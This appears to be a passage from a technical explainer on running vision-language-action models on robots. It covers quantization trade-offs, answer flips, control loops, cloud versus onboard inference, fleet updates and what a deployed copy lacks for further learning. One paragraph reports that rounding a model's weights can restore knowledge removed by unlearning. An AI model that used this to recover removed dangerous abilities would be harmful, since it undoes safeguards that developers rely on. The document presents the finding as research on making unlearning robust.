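Compression can harm a robot's performance by slowing its policy as well as by making the policy's outputs less accurate, because the robot's surroundings keep changing while the policy computes. The first widely used open vision-language-action (VLA) model is a clear example. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports 80 trials at each precision with a real arm whose controller expected five commands a second. In a second set of trials, the arm finished each movement before the policy chose the next, which removed the effect of speed.

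| Bits | Memory | Success, arm keeps moving | Success, arm waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.8 GB | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 10.2 GB | 58.1% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 7.0 GB | 71.9% | 68.8% |

The 8-bit version had a smaller rounding error than the 4-bit version but performed worst of the three, because the extra work of converting its numbers limited it to 1.2 commands a second. The 4-bit version produced 3 a second. An arm moving at 10 cm a second travels about 8 cm between commands with the 8-bit version and 3 cm with the 4-bit version, compared with 2 cm in the demonstrations it learned from. When the arm waited for each new command before moving again, all three versions performed equally well within the margin of error.

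Later VLAs lose just as little success at 4 bits in simulation, but they seldom run faster. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested π0.5 for 2,000 attempts at each precision on LIBERO, and again on LIBERO-plus, which changes things like the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. The figures below are for plain rounding on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Each call to the policy produces a sequence of ten movements. Memory is in GiB, each about 1.07 GB. The LoopQ software did not run the 3-bit version, so the last two rows use another program and should be compared only with each other.

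| Bits | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Peak memory | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.5% | 86.6% | 7.0 GiB | 15.0 |
| 8 | 96.7% | 87.7% | 4.6 GiB | 14.1 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 86.9% | 3.2 GiB | 12.0 |
| 16 (other program) | 97.0% | 82.9% | 6.7 GiB | 11.3 |
| 3 (other program) | 95.7% | 78.1% | 3.3 GiB | 8.7 |

The slowdown comes from the way a VLA works. Smaller weights speed up a chatbot because it has to read them all again for each token. π0.5 processes its images and instruction, a total of 968 tokens, in a single pass, so it reads each weight once for all of them, and the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. The chip also has to unpack the codes into 16-bit numbers before it can multiply. The part of the network that generates movements does spend much of its time waiting for memory, but most methods leave it at 16 bits. In the standard software, a call takes 130.5 milliseconds,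 and the layers that developers usually compress account for 11 of them. If those layers took no time, the policy would be only 1.09 times as fast.

Results differed on other hardware. On an Nvidia L4, a smaller server chip with slower memory, the best 4-bit versions ran 4 to 14% faster than the 16-bit ones. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, every 4-bit version was slower, by up to 93%. Developers of compression methods nonetheless report large gains, with speeds 1.47 times the original in *QVLA* (2026) and 2.93 times in *HBVLA* (2026), which uses roughly one bit per weight. Bukhari and colleagues found that QVLA's published code only imitates the rounding, using ordinary arithmetic, so nobody can check its speed. By their measurements, a robot maker who needs faster control would do better to optimise the software first, since compiling the uncompressed π0.5 for the chip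 made it 3.8 times as fast.

To do the arithmetic itself in few bits, a developer also has to round the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, which is much riskier. When Xu and colleagues used plain rounding to reduce both weights and activations to 4 bits, three of the four VLAs they tested had zero success on every group of LIBERO tasks. More careful methods avoid this failure. In *FoldQuantVLA*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a policy compressed with such a method on real robots. It succeeded in 80.0% of 80 trials, and in 92.5% after they kept some sensitive layers at 8 bits.

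Sometimes rounding a single layer causes most of the loss in performance. With all its weights rounded to 3 bits, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 8.0% of long tasks, down from 92.5%. Xu and colleagues then restored the last layer to full precision, and the success rate rose to 93.5%. That layer turns the network's calculations into arm movements and holds 28,672 of its 7.4 billion weights. The corresponding layer in π0.5 tolerated rounding well, so each model has to be tested to find which layers need full precision.

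Tests on physical arms are fewer and less consistent. *ActQuant* (2026) reports 75.0% success for a 3-bit π0.5, against 77.5% at 16 bits, a difference of two trials in 80. Xu and colleagues found that 3-bit weights substantially reduced success on their own robot tasks, although the same precision had looked harmless for π0.5 in simulation. Rounding the activations to 8 bits as well as the weights to 4 lowered success by a further 18 to 40 points. In *Quantize by Doing* (2026), settings chosen in simulation caused no detectable loss on a real arm for one VLA but failed for π0.5. Eight-bit weights have worked well in every test apart from their effect on speed, but a 4-bit policy needs to be tested on the actual robot.

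### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

Two models can have the same score and still disagree on many questions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with their compressed versions, question by question. Six kinds of quantization changed accuracy by 2 points at most, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one of the 8-bit methods caused almost no flips. Flips also rose steadily as the researchers pruned more weights or layers, even while accuracy barely changed.

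The right answers a model gains and loses through compression nearly cancel out because the model is less confident in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. When Dutta and colleagues used AWQ to round the weights of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 to 4 bits, 6.0% of its right answers and 14.6% of its wrong ones changed on a multiple-choice test. If a model starts with 500 right answers out of 1,000, these rates would make 30 right answers wrong and change 73 wrong ones. With four options per question, a little over a third of those 73, or about 27, might become right. The score would then fall from 50.0% to 49.7%, although 57 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

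Newer models show the effect too. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, counted 265 flips in 9,000 answers from a 4-bit model that answers questions about images, with hardly any change in accuracy. A developer can estimate the number of changed decisions without an answer key. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, used the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the spoon example it is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of tokens for which the model's first choice changed was close to the average total variation, so an average of 0.03 corresponds to a changed first choice for about 3% of tokens. Batch size alone can also change an answer, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reruns the uncompressed model with different batches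 to count the flips that occur without compression.

Whether flips matter depends on which inputs they affect. A user interviewed for *Compress and Compare* (2024) found that a compressed image classifier had lost 22% of its accuracy on stoves, against a few percent overall. For robots, the damage tends to appear in unfamiliar conditions. In a comparison by Bukhari and colleagues, QuantVLA, a compression method designed for VLAs, left the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 policy almost unchanged on LIBERO, at 92.8%, but lowered it by 4.2 points on the altered tasks of LIBERO-plus. Simple rounding to 4 bits did not lower the policy's success rate on either benchmark. A small error can be harmless when a policy is confident about its next movement, but may lead to the wrong movement when a new camera angle has made the policy unsure.

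Compression can also bring back abilities that a developer had tried to remove. In unlearning, a developer trains a model to forget something, such as the text of certain books, while changing the rest as little as possible. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that retained 13% of the targeted knowledge after such training. Rounding its weights raised that to about 89%.

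Rounding can undo unlearning because it gives nearby weights the same code. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.034 to 0.031 and the scale is 0.01, both values have code 3, so the rounded weight is the same as if the unlearning had never happened. *QUAIL* (2026) shows that this is likely whenever the change is smaller than half the scale. For weights spread evenly between the stored values, a change of 0.003 would leave about 70% of the codes the same. Gentle unlearning, which makes small changes to protect the model's other abilities, is therefore the easiest to undo.

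*KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose effects largely survived rounding the weights to 8 and 4 bits, although the 4-bit models lost some of their general ability. A developer who removes a dangerous ability from a 16-bit model still has to test each compressed version separately.

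## Installing a model in a robot

To install a model in a robot, engineers have to run it in a control loop fast enough to keep up with changes around the robot. Delay matters more here than in a chatbot, because a robot that takes two seconds to respond may reach for a cup that someone has already moved. Engineers also have to connect the model to the robot's particular cameras, joints and motors.

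### From camera image to motor command

Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to put a cup on a shelf. The robot's computer takes the latest image from each camera and reads the angle of each joint. It shrinks the images to the size the network expects, scales the joint angles to the range used in training and turns the instruction into tokens. The network encodes the images, processes them together with the instruction and generates numbers that stand for movements. Software converts these numbers into target positions, and a motor controller drives the joints towards them. The cycle then repeats with new images.

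Many VLAs generate a sequence of movements, known as an action chunk, in each call. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated how long a call should take for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, with three cameras and 50 actions per chunk. The table compares the Jetson AGX Thor, a robot computer, with Nvidia's B100, a data-centre chip.

| Part of the call | Jetson Thor | B100 |
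|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 6.1 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Processing images and instruction | 20.3 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Generating 50 actions | 26.2 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Total | 52.6 ms | 3.2 ms |

Most of the difference comes from memory speed. The Thor can read about 270 GB a second, and the B100 can read 8,000 GB. Capacity is less of a problem. The Thor has 128 GB of memory, so a VLA with 16.7 billion weights would fit easily, but by the same calculation it would run at only 2.1 calls a second.

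These figures assume software that uses the chip perfectly. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs on a real Thor, which draws between 40 and 130 watts. With its ordinary software, π0.5 took 318 ms to produce ten actions from two camera images. Compiling the model made it 2.5 times as fast, a specialised program for running VLAs made it another 1.8 times as fast, and storing the weights in fewer bits made it another 1.6 times as fast, which cut the time to 44 ms. The 4-bit versions of π0.5 described earlier, which ran slower than the original on a Thor, did not use the specialised program. So far, the specialised program supports only two of the 18 models in 4 bits.

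The robot's reaction time also includes the camera's delay. At 30 images a second, up to 33 ms can pass before an image shows that the cup has moved. If the robot starts a call at once, it can respond about 350 ms after the change with the slow version of π0.5 and 77 ms with the fast one. Before the robot responds, a cup sliding at 20 cm a second would travel 7 cm with the slow version and 1.5 cm with the fast one.

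Once the network is fast, the steps around it take up a larger share of the time. For Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, preparing the images and instruction on the CPU rose from 12% to 39% of the time per call as the researchers sped up everything else. A third of that preparation time was spent waking idle CPU cores.

The number of weights is a poor predictor of a model's speed. In the measurements by Xu and colleagues, it explained only 9% of the variation in speed between models on the Thor. GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion weights and VLA-0 has 3.8 billion, but a call to VLA-0 takes 6.3 seconds, 53 times as long as a call to GR00T N1.7. VLA-0 generates its movements as 208 tokens, one at a time, and each token requires a pass through the whole model. GR00T N1.7 starts from random numbers and refines all the movements together in a few steps.

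### How chunks hide the delay

Suppose a call to the model takes 400 ms and returns a chunk of 50 actions lasting 50 ms each, or 2.5 seconds of movement. If the robot waits for each call to finish before moving again, it stands still for 400 ms after every chunk. To avoid the pause, the program can take new images and start the next call when eight actions (400 ms) remain, so that the new chunk arrives just as the old one runs out. The first eight actions in the new chunk cover the 400 ms that have already passed, so the program skips them and starts with the ninth.

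The arm now moves without pauses, but it still reacts slowly. If someone moves the cup just after the cameras take their images, the robot spends the next 2.5 seconds reaching for the old place, because the next images come 2.1 seconds later and the next chunk 0.4 seconds after that.

Engineers can shorten this time by lowering the execution horizon, the number of actions the robot carries out before it plans again. In the standard LIBERO tests of GR00T N1.7, the model generates 16 actions and the robot carries out eight. Planning more often requires more calls to the model and can make the movement less smooth, because each new chunk may differ slightly from the last.

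A model that refines the whole chunk of actions at once can produce a longer chunk in little extra time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that going from 50 actions to 250 lengthens a call on the B100 by only 11%. Because π0.5 produces long chunks, it spends less time per action than the small model VLA-Adapter, although each π0.5 call takes 4.4 times as long. Even so, when Xu and colleagues timed 19 set-ups on the Thor without optional speed-ups, only 10 produced actions as fast as the LIBERO simulator carries them out.

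Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, divides the work of controlling them among networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix* describes the first version of this control system. A network with 7 billion weights interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a second network, with 80 million weights, set targets for the upper body 200 times a second. The small network used the latest output of the large one, which could be more than a tenth of a second old. During training, Figure put the same delay between the two networks' inputs, so that the small one learned to work with slightly outdated guidance.

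Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, with 10 million weights, that commands the motors 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Each network can therefore respond to a slip or a push without waiting for the slower networks above it.

### On the robot, in the cloud, or both

Some of the networks that control a robot can run outside it. Where each network runs determines how long each call to it takes, which weights the robot stores and what the robot can do without a connection.

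| Arrangement | Weights on the robot | When the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| All on board | All of them | The robot keeps working, without remote help or updates |
| Large slow model in the cloud, small fast one on board | The small model's | The robot can finish its current step but gets no new plan |
| All in the cloud | None of the policy's | The robot has the rest of its last chunk, then must stop |

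A distant chip can be quicker than one on board the robot if the network connection is good. Jiang and colleagues also calculated the times below for π0, which include sending the images and returning the actions.

| Where π0 runs | Time per call |
|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms |
| Nearby B100, 10-gigabit cable | 3.3 ms |
| Nearby B100, Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| Nearby B100, 5G | 27.8 ms |
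| Nearby B100, 4G | 73.0 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre, reached over 4G | 273.4 ms |

The calculation uses a fixed delay for each type of network. Real wireless links sometimes stall, which matters more to a robot than the average delay. If a robot maker expects occasional half-second stalls, the robot needs at least half a second of actions in reserve.

**Some robots carry all of the model's weights on board.** Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 in July 2026 for robots that have to work without a network. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes it as a vision-language-action (VLA) model based on the company's small Gemma models and available only to selected testers. Figure also runs its Helix model on the robot, and the first version used two low-power graphics chips.

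A policy can lose some ability when it is made to run on the robot's own computer. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, reports Google DeepMind's own tests of its first on-device model and its larger robot model on seven delicate tasks, such as zipping a lunch box. After training on fewer than 100 examples, the on-device model succeeded in about 68% of attempts and the larger one in 80%.

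**A slow model in the cloud and a fast one on board.** How well this split works depends on what passes between the two models. If the cloud model sends a short instruction such as "pick up the cup" every few seconds, almost any connection is good enough. But in many VLAs, the part that generates movements reads the large model's internal calculations directly. Jiang and colleagues found that downloading these for a single call would take 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. Splitting π0 this way was always slower than running it all on the server, and usually slower than running it all on the robot.

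Google DeepMind's own system has the looser kind of division. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people, plans the steps and sends them to a VLA. It also monitors for people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop. Developers can access ER 2 through Google's online services. If a robot reaches ER 2 this way, losing the connection removes both the planner and a safety check, while the VLA on board can still move the arms. The model card recommends further protection closer to the motors, including collision avoidance, force control and safety mechanisms built for the particular robot.

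When all inference runs in the cloud, the robot sends images and receives actions, as in the 96-robot study described in a later section. The operator can use a model too large for any onboard computer, and someone who steals the robot does not get the weights. But if the robot loses contact just after receiving 50 actions of 50 ms each, it can keep moving for at most 2.5 seconds, and those movements won't account for anything that has changed since the last image.

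A sensible design would have the robot slow down before the chunk runs out and then hold its position. That is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table. A humanoid that stopped all its motors would fall over, so the network or program that keeps it balanced has to run on the robot itself. Stopping may also be dangerous if the robot is carrying a hot pan or standing in a doorway during a fire, so the robot needs some onboard ability to put things down and move aside.

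### The same weights in a different body

In September 2026, Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that had supplied no training data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure used one checkpoint for each of three tasks (tidying toys, folding towels and making beds) and did not adjust the weights from home to home. The robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure.

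Figure's model succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*. A version trained without Figure's large collection of recordings of human activity succeeded in 9%. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the results, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The results cover new rooms and objects, but they don't show how the model performs on a robot that differs from the ones used in training.

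Two robots from the same production line can differ enough to affect how well the same policy works. If the sensor in one robot's shoulder reads 1° too high, a hand 60 cm from the shoulder ends up about 1 cm from where the policy sent it, which can be enough to miss a handle. A camera tilted by 2° makes an object a metre away appear about 3.5 cm from its true position. Worn gears add looseness, so a joint may stop in a slightly different place depending on which way it was turning.

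Engineers calibrate each robot by measuring these errors and storing corrections in its own file. Software applies the corrections to sensor readings before they reach the network and to commands after they leave it, so every robot can keep the same weights. The policy can also correct some errors, because new images show how far the hand is from the cup, but only if it plans again before the fingers close. A poorly calibrated robot therefore performs worse when the policy plans long chunks of actions.

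Developers can also train a network to handle differences between robots. Figure trained its balance network in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments with randomly varied conditions. Such training typically varies properties such as friction, weight and motor strength. A network that works across the whole range should work on any real robot within it. Figure says the network works across its fleet, but gives no measurements of how much its robots differ or how their success rates vary. The first Helix ran with identical weights on two robots that put away groceries together. This shows that copying can work without retraining, but two robots provide little evidence about a fleet of thousands.

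A new model of robot brings larger changes. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that each of Figure 03's cameras has a 60% wider field of view than Figure 02's and delivers images with a quarter of the delay. The newer robot also has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. A network trained to use those sensors would lack some of its inputs on a Figure 02. If an arm has six joints where the original had seven, the network's outputs no longer correspond to the arm's motors.

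Developers usually deal with this by fine-tuning the model on the new robot. Google DeepMind trained the first on-device model only for ALOHA, a two-armed research robot, then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and to Apollo, a humanoid. For On-Device 2, Parada claims that adapting to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples, even when its shape and sensors are very different.

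The Google DeepMind model card gives success rates for two robots that were new to the model at this stage. SO101 is a small, inexpensive arm, and Dexmate is a larger machine. Each cell shows the success rate with the least training data, followed by the rate with the most.

| Robot | First on-device version | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

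In these tests, the new version learned to control a new body much faster than the old one. But even with the most training data, it failed in a quarter of attempts on Dexmate and nearly half on SO101. The card gives the data as average hours per task, so a robot with many jobs may need far more than a few hours in total. It also lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the model's weaknesses. A robot maker can expect a copied policy to shorten training for a new body, but must still collect examples and test the result.

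### Sending a new version to robots in use

Updating the weights on a fleet of robots by hand would take too long, so makers can send new versions over the network. The package should contain everything that must accompany the weights, plus a list of compatible robot models. It should not overwrite any robot's calibration file, because using another robot's corrections would bring back the errors described above.

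Before sending the package, the maker computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Each robot holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. The robot rejects a package if the signature is invalid or the hash does not match the file it received. The signature shows who approved the package and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the new policy works well.

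A well-designed robot downloads the new version beside the old one while it keeps working. It switches over when it is charging or otherwise idle, runs the network on stored images with known correct outputs, and tries a few slow movements. If any check fails, it returns to the old version. The robot needs these tests even when only the software has changed. Xu and colleagues found that compiling π0.5 altered its actions and could reverse a command to the gripper, so the gripper might open when it should close.

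In a staged release, the maker updates a few robots first and the rest later. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile by an investment research firm, reports that 40 Figure 03 robots work at the BMW plant in South Carolina. Suppose the operator of a fleet that size installs a new policy on two robots that each do 100 tasks a day. If the policy has a dangerous fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks, the operator needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it. The two robots would take 15 days to do that many. All 40 would take less than a day, but then every robot would have the fault.

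The operator can reverse a bad release, or roll it back, if the robots still have the old version. But robots commonly refuse any version older than the one they run, because an attacker who finds a flaw in an old version could send it to them again with a signature that is still valid. This rule also blocks legitimate rollbacks. One solution is for the maker to sign a separate permission that names the old version and expires after a few days.

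Restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour. An adapter trained for the new version may not work with the old one, and the notes the robot stored in the meantime may describe skills it no longer has. Operators therefore need to save adapters and notes along with the weights.

With cloud inference, the operator replaces the weights file on the server, and every connected robot uses the new policy from its next call. The operator can also easily release an update in stages, because the server can send some robots' images to the new version and the rest to the old. Robots with onboard weights are harder to update together. Some may be switched off or out of range for weeks, so an operator who finds a dangerous fault cannot count on removing it from the whole fleet at once.

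## What a deployed copy lacks compared with its training setup

The package sent to a robot contains what the robot needs to act but leaves out most of what the developer used to train the policy. The copy can't keep learning unless someone supplies the missing parts needed for learning.

### The parts of a training setup

| Part | What it does | Comes with the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the outputs | Yes, often rounded |
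| Normalisation figures | Scale the inputs | Yes |
| Gradients | Give the direction of each change | No, but every training step makes new ones |
| Optimizer state | Sets the size of each change | Usually not |
| Training data | Supplies examples with right answers | Usually not |
| Reward or value network | Scores attempts | Usually not |
| Simulator | Lets the policy practise without a robot | Usually not |
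| Evaluation set | Shows whether an update helped | Usually not |
| People | Demonstrate tasks, label results, choose the data | No |

A developer who pauses a training run saves more data than a deployed robot receives. The instructions for PyTorch, a widely used training library, tell users to save the optimizer state as well as the weights, and suggest adding the point reached in the data and the latest loss. Some developers publish all of this. *pi0-FAST Fine-Tuning*, a set of checkpoints for a two-armed robot, has separate folders for the weights, the optimizer state and the normalisation figures.

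Losing the optimizer state does little lasting harm. Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Slightly simplified, its update is

w ← w − η × m/√v

If a weight's gradients keep the same sign, m/√v stays near 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about η at every step. If the sign keeps changing, the gradients cancel out in m and the weight hardly moves. A copy without these averages has only one gradient per weight at its first step, so every weight moves by the full η, even where the gradient is mostly noise. Training programs can reduce this effect by starting with a very small η and raising it as the averages take in more gradients. The recipe in *pi0-FAST Fine-Tuning* raises η over the first 1,000 of its 7,000 steps.

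A missing value network is harder to replace. π*0.6 (2025) describes a robot policy that improves through its own attempts. Its developers trained a value network alongside the policy to help tell better actions from worse ones. The robot can move without the value network, but it would need something similar to learn from its attempts in the same way.

### Memory

During training, a computer holds several numbers for every weight. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes per weight for the Adam optimizer with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. The table applies it to a 7-billion-weight model and to π0.5, which has 3.36 billion weights.

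| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | 7 billion weights | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Precise master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | 13.4 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB | 26.9 GB |
| Total for training | 16 | 112 GB | 53.8 GB |

Inference needs only the memory in the first row, or a quarter of it at 4 bits, which is 3.5 GB for the larger model and 1.7 GB for π0.5.

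Training also has to store the activations that pass between layers. In the motor example, the gradient depended on the input x, so the program still needed x after making the prediction. Training a large network likewise requires keeping the inputs to all its layers, whereas inference can discard them as it goes. For a language model with 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues report that the 16 bytes per weight take up 24 GB, and the activations from 32 texts of a thousand tokens each take up about 60 GB more. Recalculating most of the activations when they are needed reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

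A current robot computer may have enough memory for all this. The Jetson AGX Thor has 128 GB, more than twice the 53.8 GB for π0.5. Physical Intelligence lists more than 8 GB for running one of its policies and more than 70 GB for training all the weights. For RoboTwin, a platform for testing robot policies in simulation, the listed requirement for training all the weights is more than 100 GB when processing 32 examples at a time. Both training requirements would fit on the Thor, although RoboTwin's would leave little room for the robot's other software. The chips in both lists are desktop or data-centre chips, so someone would still have to get the training software working on a Thor.

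Smaller robot computers don't have enough memory to train all of π0.5's weights this way. Nvidia also sells a 64 GB version of the Thor, which has less than Physical Intelligence's 70 GB figure for this training. The Unitree G1, a humanoid used in many research projects, can carry a Jetson Orin NX, which has at most 16 GB, enough only to run the model. The methods in a later section need less memory because they train fewer weights or store less for each one.

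### Time and energy

During inference, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training needs those 2 operations, 2 more to calculate the weight's gradient, and another 2 to pass the error back to the previous layer, so it takes about three times as much computation per example as inference.

For the 968 tokens in each call to π0.5, inference takes roughly

2 × 3.36 billion × 968 ≈ 6.5 trillion operations,

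and one training example about 19.5 trillion. This is a little too high, because some weights handle only part of the input. The *pi0-FAST Fine-Tuning* recipe, for a related model, has 7,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 448,000 examples. For π0.5 that would come to about 8.7 × 10¹⁸ operations.

When Bukhari and colleagues ran a compiled π0.5 on a Thor, one call took 126 milliseconds and the module used 11.5 joules. At three times this per training example, or 0.38 seconds and 34.5 joules, the whole recipe would take about 47 hours and 4.3 kilowatt-hours. Nvidia's advertised speed for the Thor, up to 2,070 trillion operations a second, would cut the time to 70 minutes, but it is a worse guide because it applies to 4-bit numbers and a special pattern of zeros in the weights, and ordinary training has neither.

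The true figure could easily be half or twice as much. Each training example needs only one of the ten rounds in which π0.5 refines its movements, which would save time, but updating billions of weights after every batch would add some. Even so, the estimate suggests that a robot could do this training on its charger in about six eight-hour nights. Training on battery power would be impractical because it would use 4.3 kWh, more than twice the capacity of a 2 kWh battery, and the chip could not control the robot at full speed while training. A single update from 64 examples would take only about 24 seconds.

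Small policies can train on much weaker hardware. *NanoVLA* (2025) reports that fine-tuning its policy on the LIBERO tasks takes 30 to 40 hours on an entry-level graphics card or a Jetson Orin Nano, one of Nvidia's smallest robot computers.

### Missing feedback

Even with enough memory and time to learn, a home robot would seldom have the correct answers to learn from. Each update of the motor weight required the correct number of turns, which a human demonstrator supplied. When a robot puts a cup on a shelf, it can record the images and its own movements, but the recording doesn't show whether the owner wanted the cup there. If the owner moves the cup to the dishwasher an hour later, the robot may be in another room and miss the correction.

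In the laboratory, a person can supply this information. *RoboReward* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human labeller gave a robot arm a reward of +1 after each successful attempt. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 75% on one task and from 10% to 90% on another. Replacing the labeller with a model trained to judge videos of robots produced much of the same improvement. Few households would score hundreds of attempts, so an automatic judge is very important for learning at home.

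Automatic judges can be fairly accurate. *TOPReward* (2026) uses a general vision-language model without any training on examples of success and failure. It computes a score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers to a question about the video. In a test on 279 recorded attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. The model had 32 billion weights, nearly ten times as many as π0.5, so it would have to share the robot's memory with the policy or run on a server. A version with 8 billion weights reached 93.9%.

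Even a good judge can mislead a robot that is still bad at a task. Suppose a judge approves 90% of successes and, by mistake, 10% of failures. If the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the judge approves 72 successes and 2 failures. If it succeeds in only 10, the judge approves 9 successes and 9 failures, so half of the attempts the robot learns to repeat are failures. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) therefore stresses that a judge must rarely approve failures but still recognise enough successes for the robot to learn from. The mistakes can also be systematic. According to *Robometer* (2026), the RoboReward judge often gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot had handled the wrong object, and training on those marks would reinforce that error.

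So far, high accuracy on recordings has not guaranteed large gains on robots. *TOPReward* used the scores to give better examples more weight when training a small robot arm. The arm then put a toy car in a box in 3 of 10 trials, compared with 2 after ordinary imitation and 1 before training, but differences this small could be due to chance.

### Who runs the learning process

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, see the missing feedback as part of a larger gap. They argue that models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment because people run the learning process for them. Engineers choose the data, order the training stages, watch the scores and build a new model when the old one no longer fits its surroundings. They believe more data before release cannot solve this because real life keeps changing and always produces cases missing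 from any dataset.

Their proposed remedy has three parts. System A learns by observing, and System B learns by acting. System M controls what the AI pays attention to, when it learns and which kind of learning it uses. A toddler with a new toy switches between trying it out and watching another child play without being told to. They write that in today's AI, researchers and engineers make these choices.

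Robot experiments mostly fit this description. The method in *TTT-Parkour* (2026) has "test-time training" in its name, but the training took place on a workstation rather than on the robot. The researchers decided that the obstacle course called for more training, captured the course, reconstructed it in a simulator and trained the policy there with 4,096 simulated humanoids practising in parallel. They then installed the policy on a Unitree G1, whose own computer ran it 50 times a second without changing it.

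Software now does some of System M's work. In the *Robometer* experiments, the judge ended an attempt once its estimated probability of success exceeded 60%. In a two-stage task, it also determined when the robot moved on to the second stage. People still chose the tasks, the threshold and the learning rates.

Like similar claims discussed earlier, "essentially nothing" is accurate for weights in ordinary use but not for behaviour. Dupoux and colleagues list recent work on adaptation during use, but regard it as "minor variations" on a rigid system compared with a child who learns a whole language. That is a fair judgement of the scale of the learning, but they accept that some takes place.

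The argument is also weaker as a claim about what copies could do, because the fact that engineers run the learning today doesn't show that a model needs a new architecture to learn without them. Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M's rules stay fixed throughout the system's life, and an ordinary program can follow fixed rules too. A warehouse operator could write one that collects each day's failed picks, trains the policy overnight and keeps the new weights only if they pass a test. This would work where a scale or barcode scanner detects every failure. Homes have no such sensor for most tasks, and a program written for picking boxes could not train a robot to cook.

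Dupoux and colleagues say that fully autonomous learning across many areas is probably decades away. One reason is that their own method develops its controller, System M, through simulated evolution. Each candidate must complete a lifetime of learning before it can be scored, and the search may need millions of lifetimes. The forecast is less convincing if engineers, or AI agents that write training code, can build a good enough controller directly.

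### What can be restored

The device mainly limits where training happens. A G1 with 16 GB of memory cannot train all the weights of π0.5, but it can send its recordings to a server, which trains a copy and sends back the new weights. Some fleets are designed to work this way. The limit becomes serious if the robot has no connection or the owner does not want images of the home sent elsewhere.

More computing power does not make up for missing data. A server that receives a thousand hours of video without any record of success has the same problem as the robot. Someone has to demonstrate the task, label the data or correct the copy's mistakes, or the task has to produce its own signal, such as whether a door opens. The copy also lacks its original training data, so a new owner can teach it new tasks but cannot easily retrain it on the old ones, which it may forget.

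Everything else depends mainly on the operator. With the full-precision weights and some labelled examples, an engineer can compute new gradients and rebuild the optimizer state early in a training run. The operator may still refuse to resume training, because the approvals for the old weights would lapse. Another reason for caution, according to Dupoux and colleagues, is that the more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended goals.

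If the developer supplied every missing part, including the optimizer state and the original data, the copy could continue the training run from where the original stopped, with only small rounding differences. It would also have the original's weaknesses, including any loss of plasticity from long training. It would still need a person or program to decide what it should learn next.

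## How a copy with fixed weights still adapts

A copy with fixed weights can adapt only through its input. A chatbot may receive last week's notes along with today's question, and a robot's policy may receive a record of its last few seconds of movement.

### How earlier input changes later output

Nearly all current language models, and most VLAs, are transformers, which use a calculation called attention to draw on information from earlier tokens when processing each token. For every token, the program uses fixed weights to compute three lists of numbers, called the key, value and query. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. A step called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. The program then multiplies each earlier token's value by its share, adds up the results, and uses the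 total to adjust the current token's numbers.

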